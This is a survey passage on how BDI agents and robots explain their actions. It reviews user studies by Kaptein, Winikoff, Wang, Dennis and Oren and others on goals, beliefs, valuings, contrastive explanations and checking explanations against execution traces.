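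This habit can lead people to credit a robot with mental abilities it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a human trying to trick a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent of viewers explained the robot's behavior by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. Few robots can form beliefs about other people's minds, and a BDI agent that stores beliefs only about cups and balls can't. If such an agent explains itself in everyday mental language, its explanations may be easy to understand and still encourage this mistake.

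### Goals, beliefs and feelings in a diabetes coach

Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, studied explanations by a small humanoid robot that helps children manage type 1 diabetes. Kaptein programmed the robot as a BDI agent. At a diabetes camp, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents heard it describe nine things it had done for an imaginary boy called Jimmy. The robot gave two explanations for each action, one stating the parent goal and the other the enabling belief, and participants chose the one that better helped them understand the action. For example, the robot had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. It could say that it wanted to teach him to cope with low blood sugar (the goal) or that he did not yet know how to correct it (the belief).

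The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions, and the median adult for seven. Both groups significantly preferred goals, and the adults' preference was stronger (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults particularly like to know the purpose of what someone is teaching. Alternatively, children may be more motivated to take the robot's point of view, which helps them understand its beliefs.

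These families live with diabetes, so their overall preference for goals fits the idea from the firefighting and pancake studies that people who know a task favor goal explanations. But the study included no newcomers for comparison. The two explanations in the dextrose example also mean nearly the same thing, because if the robot wants to teach Jimmy something, he presumably doesn't know it yet.

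People also explain one another's behavior by referring to feelings, which a standard BDI agent does not have. Kaptein showed 547 people online a video in which a character, Robin, dealt with an upsetting encounter. An actor played Robin for some viewers, and a robot did for others. Viewers wrote why Robin had responded that way, and a program calculated the percentage of emotion words in each answer. The average was 9.4% for the actors and 7.4% for the robot. About 72% of the answers about the robot contained at least one emotion word, compared with 79% for the actors.

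Kaptein concludes that a robot must often mention emotions to explain itself as a human would. The word count is weak support for this because it ignores whose emotions the words describe. One viewer wrote that Robin "is programmed to respond this way" to the frustrations of lost customers. This answer scored 14%, well above average, although it attributes no feelings to Robin. Kaptein also chose scenes of distress, so the results are little evidence of how people would explain a robot loading a dishwasher.

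### When explanations reduced compliance

Most studies in this field last less than an hour, but Kaptein also tested explanations over two and a half to three months, with 48 Dutch and Italian children aged 6 to 14 who had diabetes. The children used an application at home in which a virtual version of the robot gave them quizzes, tips and suggestions. For each suggestion, the robot showed four tasks and recommended the top one.

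The application switched each child between three ways of presenting its advice. It gave no reason, named a learning goal ("I want you to learn..."), or expressed the goal as a feeling ("It would make me happy if you learn..."). Children followed 23% of suggestions that came without a reason, 7% of those with a plain goal and 11% of those with a feeling, although Kaptein had expected reasons to make them more willing to follow suggestions. The difference was significant when Kaptein combined the two kinds of explanation (23% against 9%, p = 0.011), but the test covered only 15 children. Explanations made no significant difference to how many quiz questions the children answered or how many extra tips they requested. Children could also press a question mark to ask for a reason, but they seldom did.

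Kaptein offers three possible reasons for the drop in compliance: the children did not read the longer text, they thought they already knew what the task would teach them, or the explanation made them stubborn. The first is hard to reconcile with the results, because a child who picked one of the four tasks at random would choose the recommended one 25% of the time. That is close to the rate without explanations and far above the rate with them. The longer text might have led children to close the screen, which counted as rejecting the suggestion. If it did not, they seem to have avoided the recommended task.

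If users avoided the task because they already knew the material, the explanation was useful, because they learned from it what the task was for and chose something else. Low compliance would then indicate that they were making informed choices, although a doctor who wanted them to practice might disagree. Kaptein recommends that future studies sometimes ask users why they chose a task.

The reasons were also somewhat arbitrary. A task could serve many learning goals, and the application mentioned one at random, so the reason it gave the child was not necessarily what had led to the recommendation.

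### The gap that goals and beliefs leave

An agent's goals and beliefs can't fully explain why it chose one available option over another. In the coffee example, the agent goes to the kitchen although it has money for the shop. Its goal of getting coffee would explain either trip, and its beliefs show only that both were possible.

In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues pointed out that the choice among applicable plans is often left to the programmer, who may simply list the plans in order in a file. Many BDI programs contain no other explanation for a choice. Ordering plans this way works when all of an agent's goals concern one kind of situation, but a home-care robot has several unrelated tasks, and its user may want it to weigh health against enjoyment in all of them.

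Cranefield and colleagues proposed that such a robot choose by values, such as health, wealth and sustainability. Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing satisfies the value. When the robot has to choose, it calculates how important each value is at that moment:

`importance = salience × f(target − current level)`

Salience is how much the value matters for the goal, and the designer supplies the function `f`. In the paper's example, a robot is choosing its user's dinner. The user most wants pizza, but eating it lowers the health level by 5, while a frozen meal raises it by 10. If health is far below its target, the robot favors the frozen meal. If health is fine and the user has not had a favorite food for a while, it favors pizza.

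Cranefield and colleagues also expected values to make explanations simpler, because one value can account for many decisions. Concern for health might explain both what the robot serves and why it recommends walking to the restaurant. A user who knows the robot's values could predict what it will do in new situations without learning a separate rule for each.

### Rules for computing an explanation

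Between 2018 and 2021, Winikoff, Sidorenko, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum developed a method that explains choices with valuings, which compare particular options and need not refer to general values. The method takes the agent's goal-plan tree, its execution trace and a question of the form "Why did you do this?", and returns a set of explanatory factors. If the action isn't in the trace, the question makes no sense and the method returns no factors. Otherwise, the method works down from the top of the tree. It ignores any branch in which the agent had not yet done anything when it took the action, because that branch could not have influenced the action.

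Beliefs come from the conditions in the tree. The program includes the preconditions of the action, because the agent could not have acted without them. At each "do one" node on the way down, it adds the condition that made the chosen option available. It also reports the conditions that ruled out other options, such as Ann's absence from her office.

If more than one option was available at a "do one" node, conditions can't explain why the agent chose one over another, so the program adds a valuing, a statement that the agent preferred the option it took. If the conditions ruled out every alternative, the program adds no valuing.

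The program includes every goal above the action except the "do one" goals. Winikoff and colleagues consider these redundant because the option below is more specific. An agent that says it wanted kitchen coffee doesn't need to add that it wanted coffee. The rule resembles the Dutch group's exception for `one` actions and, like it, can leave out an informative goal such as extinguishing a fire.

The method can also report that one action prepared for another, when the result of the earlier action is a precondition of the later one, as in "I went to the kitchen because I need to be there to get coffee." Winikoff and colleagues call this a link. The method also reports failures. Suppose Jo sets out for Ann's office, but Ann leaves for a meeting before he arrives, so he goes to the shop. The explanation then includes his failed attempt to get coffee from Ann's machine.

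Another program puts the factors into English and can give the reason for a preference. If coffee quality matters most and the agent went to the shop, the explanation is that the shop has the best coffee. If the agent went to the kitchen even though quality matters most, the explanation is that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

### Why did you take your own card?

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about paying at the shop. The method works the same way for the run in which the agent took its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. In that run, the agent had money, a colleague's card was available, and Ann was out.

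The program starts at the top goal, getting coffee, which is a "do one" node. The agent chose the kitchen option, which required an available staff card. Ann's absence ruled out her office. The shop was also an available option, so the program adds that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop.

Getting kitchen coffee is a sequence of steps. Only getting a card is relevant, because the agent had not yet started the other steps. Getting a card is another "do one" node. The agent could use its own card because it had one, but it could also have borrowed the colleague's, so the program adds a second preference. Taking its own card has the precondition that the agent has one, which is already on the list.

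The goals above the action are getting a card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. Two of them are "do one" goals, which leaves only kitchen coffee. The rules for beliefs, valuings and goals therefore give six factors:

| Factor | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A staff card was available | Belief | Condition of the kitchen option |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Failed condition of the office option |
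| I preferred the kitchen to the shop | Valuing | The shop was also possible |
| I had my own card | Belief | Condition and precondition of taking it |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | The colleague's card was also possible |
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Goal | The only goal above the action that is not "do one" |

The rule for links would add that the agent needed a card to get coffee from the kitchen machine.

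This answer is long for a question about a card. Part of it explains why the agent was going to the kitchen, which the user may already know. The first belief on the list also follows from the fourth factor, since an agent with its own card has a card available. Winikoff and colleagues allow for filtering the factors, but which ones to keep depends on what users want to hear.

The agent can explain why it preferred the kitchen, because the tree lists quality, price and distance for each source of coffee. The tree has no comparable information about the cards, so the agent can only state that it preferred its own card. Neither explanation shows whether the agent really compared the options it mentions.

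### What people thought of the valuings

In their first evaluation, Winikoff and colleagues gave 109 people online a description of the coffee scenario. Each person learned which coffee the agent had fetched, then ranked five explanations from best to worst:

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money |
| General valuing | This is the best possible coffee available |
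| Specific valuing | This coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | I had no money; Ann was in her room |
| Goal and enabling belief | I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room |

People ranked the specific valuing and the combination of a valuing with beliefs above the other three explanations. In two of the three groups, they also preferred the combination to the specific valuing. The general valuing ranked last except among people whose agent had gone to the shop, for whom the claim about the best coffee was informative.

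Harbers and colleagues had recommended a goal with an enabling belief as the default explanation, but hadn't tested the two as a pair. In the coffee scenario, the pair did worse than both of the favorites. It may still be a good default for other actions, because this scenario is about a choice between several sources, and neither the goal nor the belief compares them.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report a second evaluation, which they first described in 2021. They asked students and social media users to imagine SAM, a phone assistant that acts on its own initiative. The user normally walks or cycles home, but today SAM has bought a bus ticket without asking. The longest explanation stated that no bicycle was available and there was money for a ticket (beliefs), that the bus was fastest and SAM believed speed mattered most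 to the user (a valuing), that the user needed a ticket to take the bus (a link), and that SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus (a goal). The other four explanations left out some of these parts.

| Explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | First |
| Valuing, beliefs, goal and link | Joint second |
| Valuing | Joint second |
| Beliefs | Joint last |
| Beliefs and goal | Joint last |

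In a statistical model, including a valuing in an explanation multiplied by about 11 the odds that people would prefer it. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and goals by 1.7, while a link cut them by more than two thirds.

The estimates for goals and links are less certain than the one for valuings. Only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link, and Winikoff and Sidorenko don't recommend dropping links yet. That explanation also contained a goal, so the model could separate the two effects only by comparing the explanation that gave beliefs alone with the one that gave beliefs and a goal. People's rankings of those two did not differ significantly.

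The importance of valuings makes sense in this scenario because only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking. The lack of a bicycle explains why the user couldn't cycle, and the money explains how SAM could buy a ticket, but the user could still have walked. The valuing was also the only part of the explanation that mentioned what the user cared about, which may have added to its appeal. Neither evaluation tested an action for which the agent had only one option, in which case the method would not produce a valuing.

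Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that single-element explanations, which several earlier studies had used, are too short. People preferred an explanation that combined a valuing with beliefs to one that gave either alone, but adding a goal to the beliefs did not significantly improve the explanation's ranking.

Before reading about SAM, participants also answered questions about their trust in technology and their attitude to AI. Later, they rated their agreement with the statement that they trusted SAM because it could give them a relevant explanation. Among 74 people, the correlation between general trust and trust in SAM was 0.46. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging because it suggests that general attitudes influence trust in a particular system without determining it, so explanations could also have an effect. But everyone received explanations, so the survey can't show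 that they increased anyone's trust.

### A kitchen robot that does something unexpected

In the SAM scenario, the user pressed a button to request an explanation. A household robot could instead work out when its user needs one. Wang and colleagues looked at when to explain and what to say. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot to move the dirty cups from a table to the dishwasher. Although the table is nearer, the robot goes to the dishwasher first because the dishwasher door is closed.

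They showed 33 students, researchers and faculty members a picture of a kitchen and descriptions of up to six situations, each with an action that people were likely to find odd. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. They then rated the usefulness of six explanations on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
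|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

Key contextual factors are the beliefs or conditions behind the robot's current plan, such as the closed dishwasher door. People found them more useful than a longer list of beliefs. But the differences among the explanations at the top of the table are small compared with the gap between the best explanations and the goal alone.

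Surprise also predicted whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6), which would raise a 50% chance of wanting an explanation to about 77%. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The study did not include routine actions, so it doesn't show how often people want those explained.

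### Two algorithms for explaining surprises

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues wrote one algorithm to decide when to explain an action and another to decide what to say.

The timing algorithm stores, for each action, the set of actions that the user expects to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks each pair of neighboring steps. If the later step is not in the earlier step's set, the algorithm marks it for explanation and adds it to that set, so that the robot won't explain the same sequence again. A designer can start with empty sets, so the robot explains every new sequence once, or fill in obvious pairs such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have separate sets.

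This simple model of surprise can miss things. Once the robot has explained why it went from one action to another, it stays silent the next time it does so, even if it has a different reason. The published version also compares only steps within the same plan, so it never checks a plan's first step. In the dishwasher example, the surprising move seems to be the first step of the plan for opening the door.

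The content algorithm collects the context conditions of the current plan and the plans above it. It then looks ahead for the next action that will change one of those conditions, and returns the conditions and the steps up to and including that action. For the dishwasher, the condition is that the door is closed, and the steps are going to the dishwasher and opening it. In English, the robot could say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going over to open it."

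This short answer works because it involves few conditions. In a deeper tree, the algorithm would collect every condition on the way up, and the result could resemble the extensive list of beliefs that people had found less useful. The algorithm also leaves out valuings, so if the robot could have washed the cups by hand, the explanation would not include why the robot preferred the dishwasher. None of the six explanations in the survey stated a preference, so the results can't show whether a stated preference would have scored higher than the contextual factors.

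Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms in a simulated household robot. They did not show the resulting explanations to users, so the ratings support the kind of content they chose but not the sentences their program produces.

### Why the goal scored so low

The average of 1.59 for a high-level goal appears to reverse earlier findings, in which navy instructors, cooks and families with diabetes all tended to favor goals. The most likely reason is that the user in the kitchen had already given the order, so a robot that says it wants to load the dishwasher is only repeating it. The diabetes robot chose its own teaching goals, so people could learn something from hearing them.

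Wang and colleagues also tested a different kind of goal. The earlier preference was mostly for the parent goal, which is the one directly above the action, and novices in the firefighting study rarely chose the next goal up. For a robot on its way to the dishwasher, the parent goal would be to open the door, which is much more informative than the goal of loading the cups. The survey did not test such a goal on its own, though the content algorithm includes something close to it when it lists the robot's next steps.

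High-level goals were even less useful in the surprising situations. The user expected the robot to go to the table, which would also have served the goal of loading the dishwasher. Citing that goal therefore could not clear up the confusion, but citing the closed door could.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked. At the diabetes camp, people had to choose one of two short explanations. In the kitchen study, people could give a bare goal the lowest score, and they rated it alongside explanations with much more information.

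None of these studies varied only whether the user had given the order. Wang and colleagues describe a case that would allow such a test, in which one user tells the robot to clean the kitchen and another doesn't know why it is going there. Their timing algorithm could trigger an explanation for the second user alone. But the content algorithm would give that user only conditions and next steps, not the order they had missed.

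## Answering why the agent did one thing instead of another, from 2021

The survey by Wang and colleagues about a kitchen robot suggested that people often ask "why" because something did not go as they expected. Someone who asks why the robot went to the dishwasher probably has another action in mind, such as going to the table. Researchers call this alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation gives only what distinguishes the action from the foil. In the robot's case, it would mention the closed dishwasher door but not the order to load the cups.

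Most earlier methods for BDI agents collected the reasons for an action without considering what the person had expected instead. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) proposed that the person and the agent compare their accounts of a run until they find where the accounts differ. In the 2026 paper that uses the coffee example, Winikoff has the agent leave out reasons that apply equally to the action the person expected.

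A mismatch does not show who is wrong, because the robot may have noticed something the user missed, or the programmer may have given it a bad plan. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that disagreement "need not indicate an error", and argues that users should be able to challenge a premise and see how the conclusion changes.

### Comparing two accounts of a run

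Dennis and Oren assume that the person and the agent each have an account of the whole run that covers which plans the agent has, which of them take priority, what it perceived and what it did. The agent's account is its execution trace, and the person's is what they think happened or should have happened.

The agent is written in SimpleBDI, a small language that Dennis and Oren designed for this work. A plan consists of a condition, some changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. The agent takes the first plan in its library whose condition holds. The language has no separate goals, so the programmer stores a goal as a belief and has a plan delete it at the right moment. Every step of the run has a number, so both parties can refer to exact times.

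The dialogue starts when one party asks why the agent did, or did not do, something at a particular time. The rules then determine which replies are possible:

- **Why an action?** Name the plan that produced it.
- **Why a plan?** State the beliefs that satisfied its condition.
- **Why a belief?** Give the perception or the earlier plan that created it.

When one party makes a statement, the other can accept it, ask for the reason behind it or contradict it. They have found a difference when one names a plan the other doesn't have, when they rank two plans differently, or when one reports a perception the other didn't know about. The dialogue traces reasons no further back than perceptions, because perceptions come from outside the program.

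In one example, a rover must drive to a waypoint and then to a site where it will drill for a sample. It makes each move only if it believes the terrain is safe, and it stops at the waypoint. The person asks why it did not make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The person names the plan they think the rover selected at time 16. When the rover asks why it would have selected that plan, the person states the three beliefs in the plan's condition. The rover agrees that it had been at the waypoint since time 14 and had held the goal of reaching the site since time 11. But the person thinks the terrain had been safe since time 6, whereas the rover stopped believing this at time 15. The person asks why, and the rover answers that it perceived the change then.

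This dialogue takes 12 moves to convey what the person could have learned from a one-line explanation. But a one-line explanation helps only if it happens to include the fact the person is missing, whereas the dialogue doesn't require the rover to guess that fact. If the person had not known about the plan, or had ranked it differently, the same rules could have revealed that instead.

In another example, a robot at a nuclear waste store has to inspect both the walls and the barrels, and the barrel plan comes first in its plan library. The person asks why it did not inspect the wall. Each party names the plan it thinks applied, and the person then says that the wall plan has priority, which ends the dialogue. The difference they have found is only in the order of the plans. But the robot never states its own ranking, so the person has to infer it from the robot's choice.

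### What the proofs guarantee

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, because each answer about why the agent had a belief or chose a plan refers to an earlier moment, and eventually there are no earlier moments left. They also prove that what each party learns about the other's account is true of that account, so the agent can't give a reason that is missing from its trace.

Their most important result concerns two parties who disagree about which action the agent took at some moment. For any such disagreement, there is a dialogue that ends by identifying an unknown plan, a difference in priority or a perception. A dialogue may not get there if someone accepts a statement they should have questioned, so Dennis and Oren recommend asking "why" about every point of disagreement instead of accepting it. Even then, a dialogue may reveal only one difference. If there are others, the parties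 have to correct their accounts and start again, and Dennis and Oren leave open how to make the corrections.

The proofs also assume that both parties correctly work out what follows from the plans and perceptions in their own accounts. A program can do this, but people forget beliefs and overlook rules. Many users would also have no account of the agent's plans. The person who asks about the rover has to name the plan it should have used and list that plan's conditions. A programmer or trained operator might manage this, but a newcomer could not.

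Dennis and Oren did not test the dialogue on people. The "human" in their examples is a second program running the same plans with different perceptions or priorities. They also left it to others to put the moves into ordinary English. Dennis and Oren later acknowledged that their system produces many dialogues with seemingly redundant digressions, and that they had picked the examples because they made intuitive sense.

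The closest evidence from people comes from rule-based systems that are not BDI agents. Xu, Collenette and colleagues argue in *Explainable Reasoning for Rule based AI* that users often struggle with the long, complex logs of such systems, and propose a dialogue instead. In a small evaluation by Xu (2022), 83.3% of participants preferred a dialogue to a tree showing the system's reasoning, and 18 participants (75%, which implies a total of 24) found the dialogue easy to understand. These results suggest that people can follow such a dialogue, but comparing it with a short written answer would have been a harder test than comparing it with a tree of formal reasoning.

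### The foil as a filter

Winikoff's method asks less of the user, who needs only an alternative in mind and not a full account of the run. It starts from the earlier method for "why" questions, which found six reasons why the agent in the coffee example took its own staff card. It treats "instead of a colleague's card" as a filter on that list, with a rule for each kind of reason:

- **Goals:** drop any goal that lies above both the action and the foil in the goal-plan tree. The agent wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it took.
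- **Beliefs that had to hold:** keep the preconditions of the action, but drop those of earlier actions and any condition that lies above both the action and the foil.
- **Reasons for a choice:** find the lowest point in the tree that lies above both the action and the foil. Keep the valuings and the failed conditions of other options from that point down to the action, and drop those from higher up.

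The rule about earlier actions draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about an action implies it was the first one they did not expect, so they need no explanation of the earlier ones.

With a colleague's card as the foil, the filter reduces the six reasons to two. Winikoff doesn't work through other foils for this action, but the same rules give a very different result if the user asks why the agent took its card instead of going to the shop:

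| Reason for taking its own card | Foil: take a colleague's card | Foil: go to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I had my own card | Keep | Keep |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Keep | Keep |
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Drop | Keep |
| A staff card was available | Drop | Keep |
| Ann was not in her office | Drop | Keep |
| I preferred the kitchen to the shop | Drop | Keep |

The two cards are alternatives near the bottom of the tree, so most of the reasons lie above the point where their paths separate, and the filter removes them. The paths to the card and the shop separate at the top, so the filter removes nothing. The answer includes Ann's absence and the preference between cards, although neither has anything to do with the shop. The filter is good at removing reasons that the action and the foil share, but it can leave in reasons that concern a third option.

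### When the user does not name a foil

People often ask "why did you do that?" without stating the alternative, or foil, they have in mind. Winikoff handles this by finding every valid foil, computing the contrastive explanation for each and combining the results. The combined explanation omits a reason only if it is irrelevant to all the foils.

A valid foil should be something the agent could have done instead of the action but did not do. Checking this exactly would require searching through possible runs, so the method tests the tree instead. The lowest node above both the action and the foil must be a choice between options, and the action and the foil must each be a possible first action of their respective options.

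In the coffee tree, taking one's own card has three valid foils: taking a colleague's card, going to the shop and going to Ann's office. If the user doesn't name a foil, the agent gives the same answer as before, because the explanation for the shop foil alone includes all six reasons. Going to the kitchen has no valid foils, because it is the second step of the kitchen plan. A program that applied the formula literally would give an empty answer to a user who asked about this step without naming a foil. It would have to give the full explanation instead.

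The method also cannot explain why the agent did not choose an alternative outside the tree. If a user asks why the agent did not send someone else for coffee, the true answer is that it has no such plan. Dennis and Oren's dialogue includes a move for this case.

### A thousand random trees

A filter can only shorten an explanation, so Winikoff tested by how much. A program generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five children per goal. These settings roughly match the tree of the pancake-making agent from the Dutch studies, which has 22 nodes. For each action and each of its valid foils, the program counted the reasons in the full and contrastive explanations.

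Contrastive explanations reduced length the most when the full explanation was long, which is when users would most need a shorter one. Once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became. Winikoff also found that contrastive explanations were substantially shorter for two trees that other researchers had written for a competition, one for controlling elevators and one for logistics.

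The program always had the foil, so these results don't apply to questions that leave it unstated. The count excluded actions without a valid foil, such as going to the kitchen. The test measured only the length of answers, and a short answer can leave out what the user wanted to know.

### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff then ran a study with adults recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did. One group then read a full explanation, another read a contrastive explanation, and a third read no explanation.

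After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who had read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their understanding. After the third scenario for each system, everyone answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations for every scenario side by side and chose between them.

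Of 161 responses, Winikoff removed 12 from people who failed both attention checks, which asked for agreement with absurd statements, and 18 from people who failed one. Winikoff removed another 27 because the short and long measures of trust did not match, leaving 104 people. Judging from the reported averages, each group had about 35 people.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in only two of the six scenarios:

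| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Reasons in the full explanation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | 5 | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | 3 | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | 4 | Full |
| Flew toward a charging station | It was not at the station yet | 4 | Full |
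| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was there with the supplies, which it had not yet delivered | 7 | No significant difference |
| Flew toward the supply depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | 7 | No significant difference |

Winikoff suggests that the contrastive answer about the spatula failed because it used an unlikely foil. It explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake to flip it, and so left out that the first side was ready. A reader who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed that fact.

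The same account fits the charging station example even better. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew off to charge. Most people would want to know why it was not guiding the rescuer, and the answer is that its battery was low. But the contrastive explanation compared flying to the station with charging there. The low battery was a reason for both, so the filter removed it from the explanation.

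The length of the explanations may also have mattered. Four of the six contrastive explanations gave only one reason, and Winikoff and Sidorenko had already found that explanations with only one element are too short. None of the explanations in the study contained a valuing, the element people had liked most in that earlier work, whereas a valuing makes up half of the contrastive answer in the coffee example. We can therefore learn little from the study about contrastive explanations of an agent's preferences.

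### Trust and confidence

Although people did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations, those who received them trusted both systems more than those who received full ones. These are the median trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

Winikoff elsewhere swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way. The difference between contrastive and full explanations was significant for the robot (p = 0.009) and, less clearly, for the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation.

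People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done what it should when it fetched the ingredients (p = 0.005) and when it mixed them by hand (p = 0.040). They felt they understood the robot's decision better in the mixing scenario (p = 0.041), but not in the other five. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario.

The survey numbered the answers about correct behavior as yes (1), no (2) and unsure (3), and Winikoff does not mention changing this. In the ingredients scenario, the contrastive group averaged 2.85, which on the original numbering would mean that nearly everyone was unsure whether a robot about to make pancakes should fetch the ingredients. Winikoff much more likely reversed the scale so that yes scored 3. If so, at least 12 of the 35 people given the full explanation did not answer yes, compared with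 at most five of the 34 given the contrastive one.

People who had read the full explanation were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation, both when the robot flipped the pancake (p = 0.010) and when the drone flew off to charge (p = 0.012). In the same two scenarios, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. People's preferences between explanations shown side by side are evidently a poor guide to how an explanation affects them.

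### How reliable the results are

The preferences are the most reliable result. They come from all 104 participants, and three of the four significant differences had p-values below 0.002. Participants always saw the full explanation first, which may have biased their choices, but order alone can't explain why they preferred different kinds of explanation in different scenarios.

The advantage in trust is less secure, partly because of how participants were excluded. Winikoff put two measures of trust, one of the main outcomes, on a ten-point scale and excluded the 27 people whose scores differed by two points or more. They were a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks. The short measure covered only whether people trusted the system, while the longer one also covered whether they could count on it to be correct all the time. A careful participant could easily trust the system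 without expecting it always to be correct. The groups ended up almost equal in size, so the exclusions probably did not affect one group much more than another. Even so, results with these people included would show whether the advantage depends on leaving them out.

The number of tests is another problem. Apart from preferences, Winikoff compared the contrastive and full groups 26 times, counting each scenario or system separately, and found five significant differences. If the explanations had made no difference, one or two would be likely by chance. Winikoff mentions no correction for this, and none of the five would remain significant under a strict one, which would require a p-value below about 0.002. All five favored contrastive explanations, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the same people gave several of the ratings, so the results are not independent.

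A mistake in the materials may have affected participants' trust in the drone. In the last two scenarios its task was to deliver supplies, but in the full explanations it had "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanations omitted the task and so avoided the error. Participants rated their overall trust in the drone right after these scenarios, and some may have trusted it less because its explanation contradicted what they had just read. The comparison for the pancake robot does not have this problem.

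Understanding was only a rating, since participants did not have to predict the system's next action or spot a mistake.

They also had no mistakes to spot, because both systems always acted correctly. That is why Winikoff can treat higher trust as a good result. With a faulty drone, full explanations might be better, since the extra reasons could help a user notice that something was wrong. To find out, researchers would have to test systems that make errors and check whether trust falls when it should.

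### Explaining compared with not explaining

Few studies have compared BDI agents that explain their behavior with ones that do not, and those studies have not shown a consistent benefit from explanations. Explanations did not make teams faster in the game of colored blocks, and they made children less likely to follow suggestions in Kaptein's diabetes study. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* also reports that, for AI more widely, explanations do not consistently help people and AI perform better together.

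Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may lower trust and confidence, and advises developers to be cautious about adding them. The full explanations in the study were clumsy. For example, the robot justified fetching the ingredients partly by stating that it had not collected them, which could make a sensible action look odd.

The actions may also have left little to explain. Few people would wonder why a robot making pancakes takes ingredients from a cupboard, or why one without a mixer stirs by hand. No participant had asked a question, and only two of the contrastive explanations named their foil. The contrastive method is meant for someone who expected a different action, but the study did not check whether participants expected one. A better test would use surprising actions and let people state their own foil, as Winikoff also recommends for systems in use.

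Outside work on BDI agents, Winikoff cites a 2021 study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. In that study, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they did make people significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

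## Checking explanations against what the agent did, from 2019

Participants in Winikoff's study could say whether an explanation made them trust the pancake robot, but they could not tell whether it was true. Checking that requires a record of the run. From 2019, several research groups built tools that keep such a record and compute explanations from it.

An explanation can be unfaithful in four ways, and each needs a different test. The table uses the run where the agent went to the kitchen for coffee. The agent had money and its own staff card, and Ann was out, so it could also have gone to the shop.

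| Test | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|
| Was the cited state recorded at the time? | "I had no money." The trace shows that the agent had money. |
| Did it affect the choice? | "I had money." This is true, but the agent did not need money for the kitchen. |
| Was anything decisive left out? | "Ann was not in her office." This rules out Ann's coffee but not the shop's. |
| Did the wording preserve what was recorded? | "I knew that Ann was out." The agent may only have lacked a belief that she was in. |

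The last example arises because "not" in a plan's condition often means only that the agent lacks the belief. An agent that had never checked Ann's office would satisfy the condition, and so would one that had found it empty.

Anyone with the trace can check whether the agent held a belief cited in an explanation. To judge whether the belief affected the choice, they also need to know what the agent would have done without it. Omissions are harder to find, because ruling them out requires knowing everything the choice depended on. To check the wording, they need to compare the English sentence with the trace entries it is based on.

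### Recording decisions as they happen

Several researchers, and an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, had called for robots to have a button that users could press to ask "why did you do that?" In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues describe a 2019 prototype for agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen. It builds on a debugging tool that lets programmers move backward through a run.

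During the run, the prototype records events such as creating an intention, finding that a plan's condition holds, selecting a plan and acting. Afterwards, it uses rules to trace an action to the plan that contained it, the plan to its trigger and condition, and a belief to its source. Dennis and Oren's dialogue later did much the same.

A Gwendolen agent can switch between several intentions, so each intention has a number. Without the numbers, the prototype might explain a step in one intention with a plan from another.

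At first, the user sees only which plan led to the action and why the agent selected it. They can then click on a belief, such as the robot's belief about its position, to ask where that belief came from. A dictionary written for each application translates program terms into English, so `enactRoute(route2, t2)` becomes "enact route2 with target t2". The phrases are fixed, so a developer can check them once.

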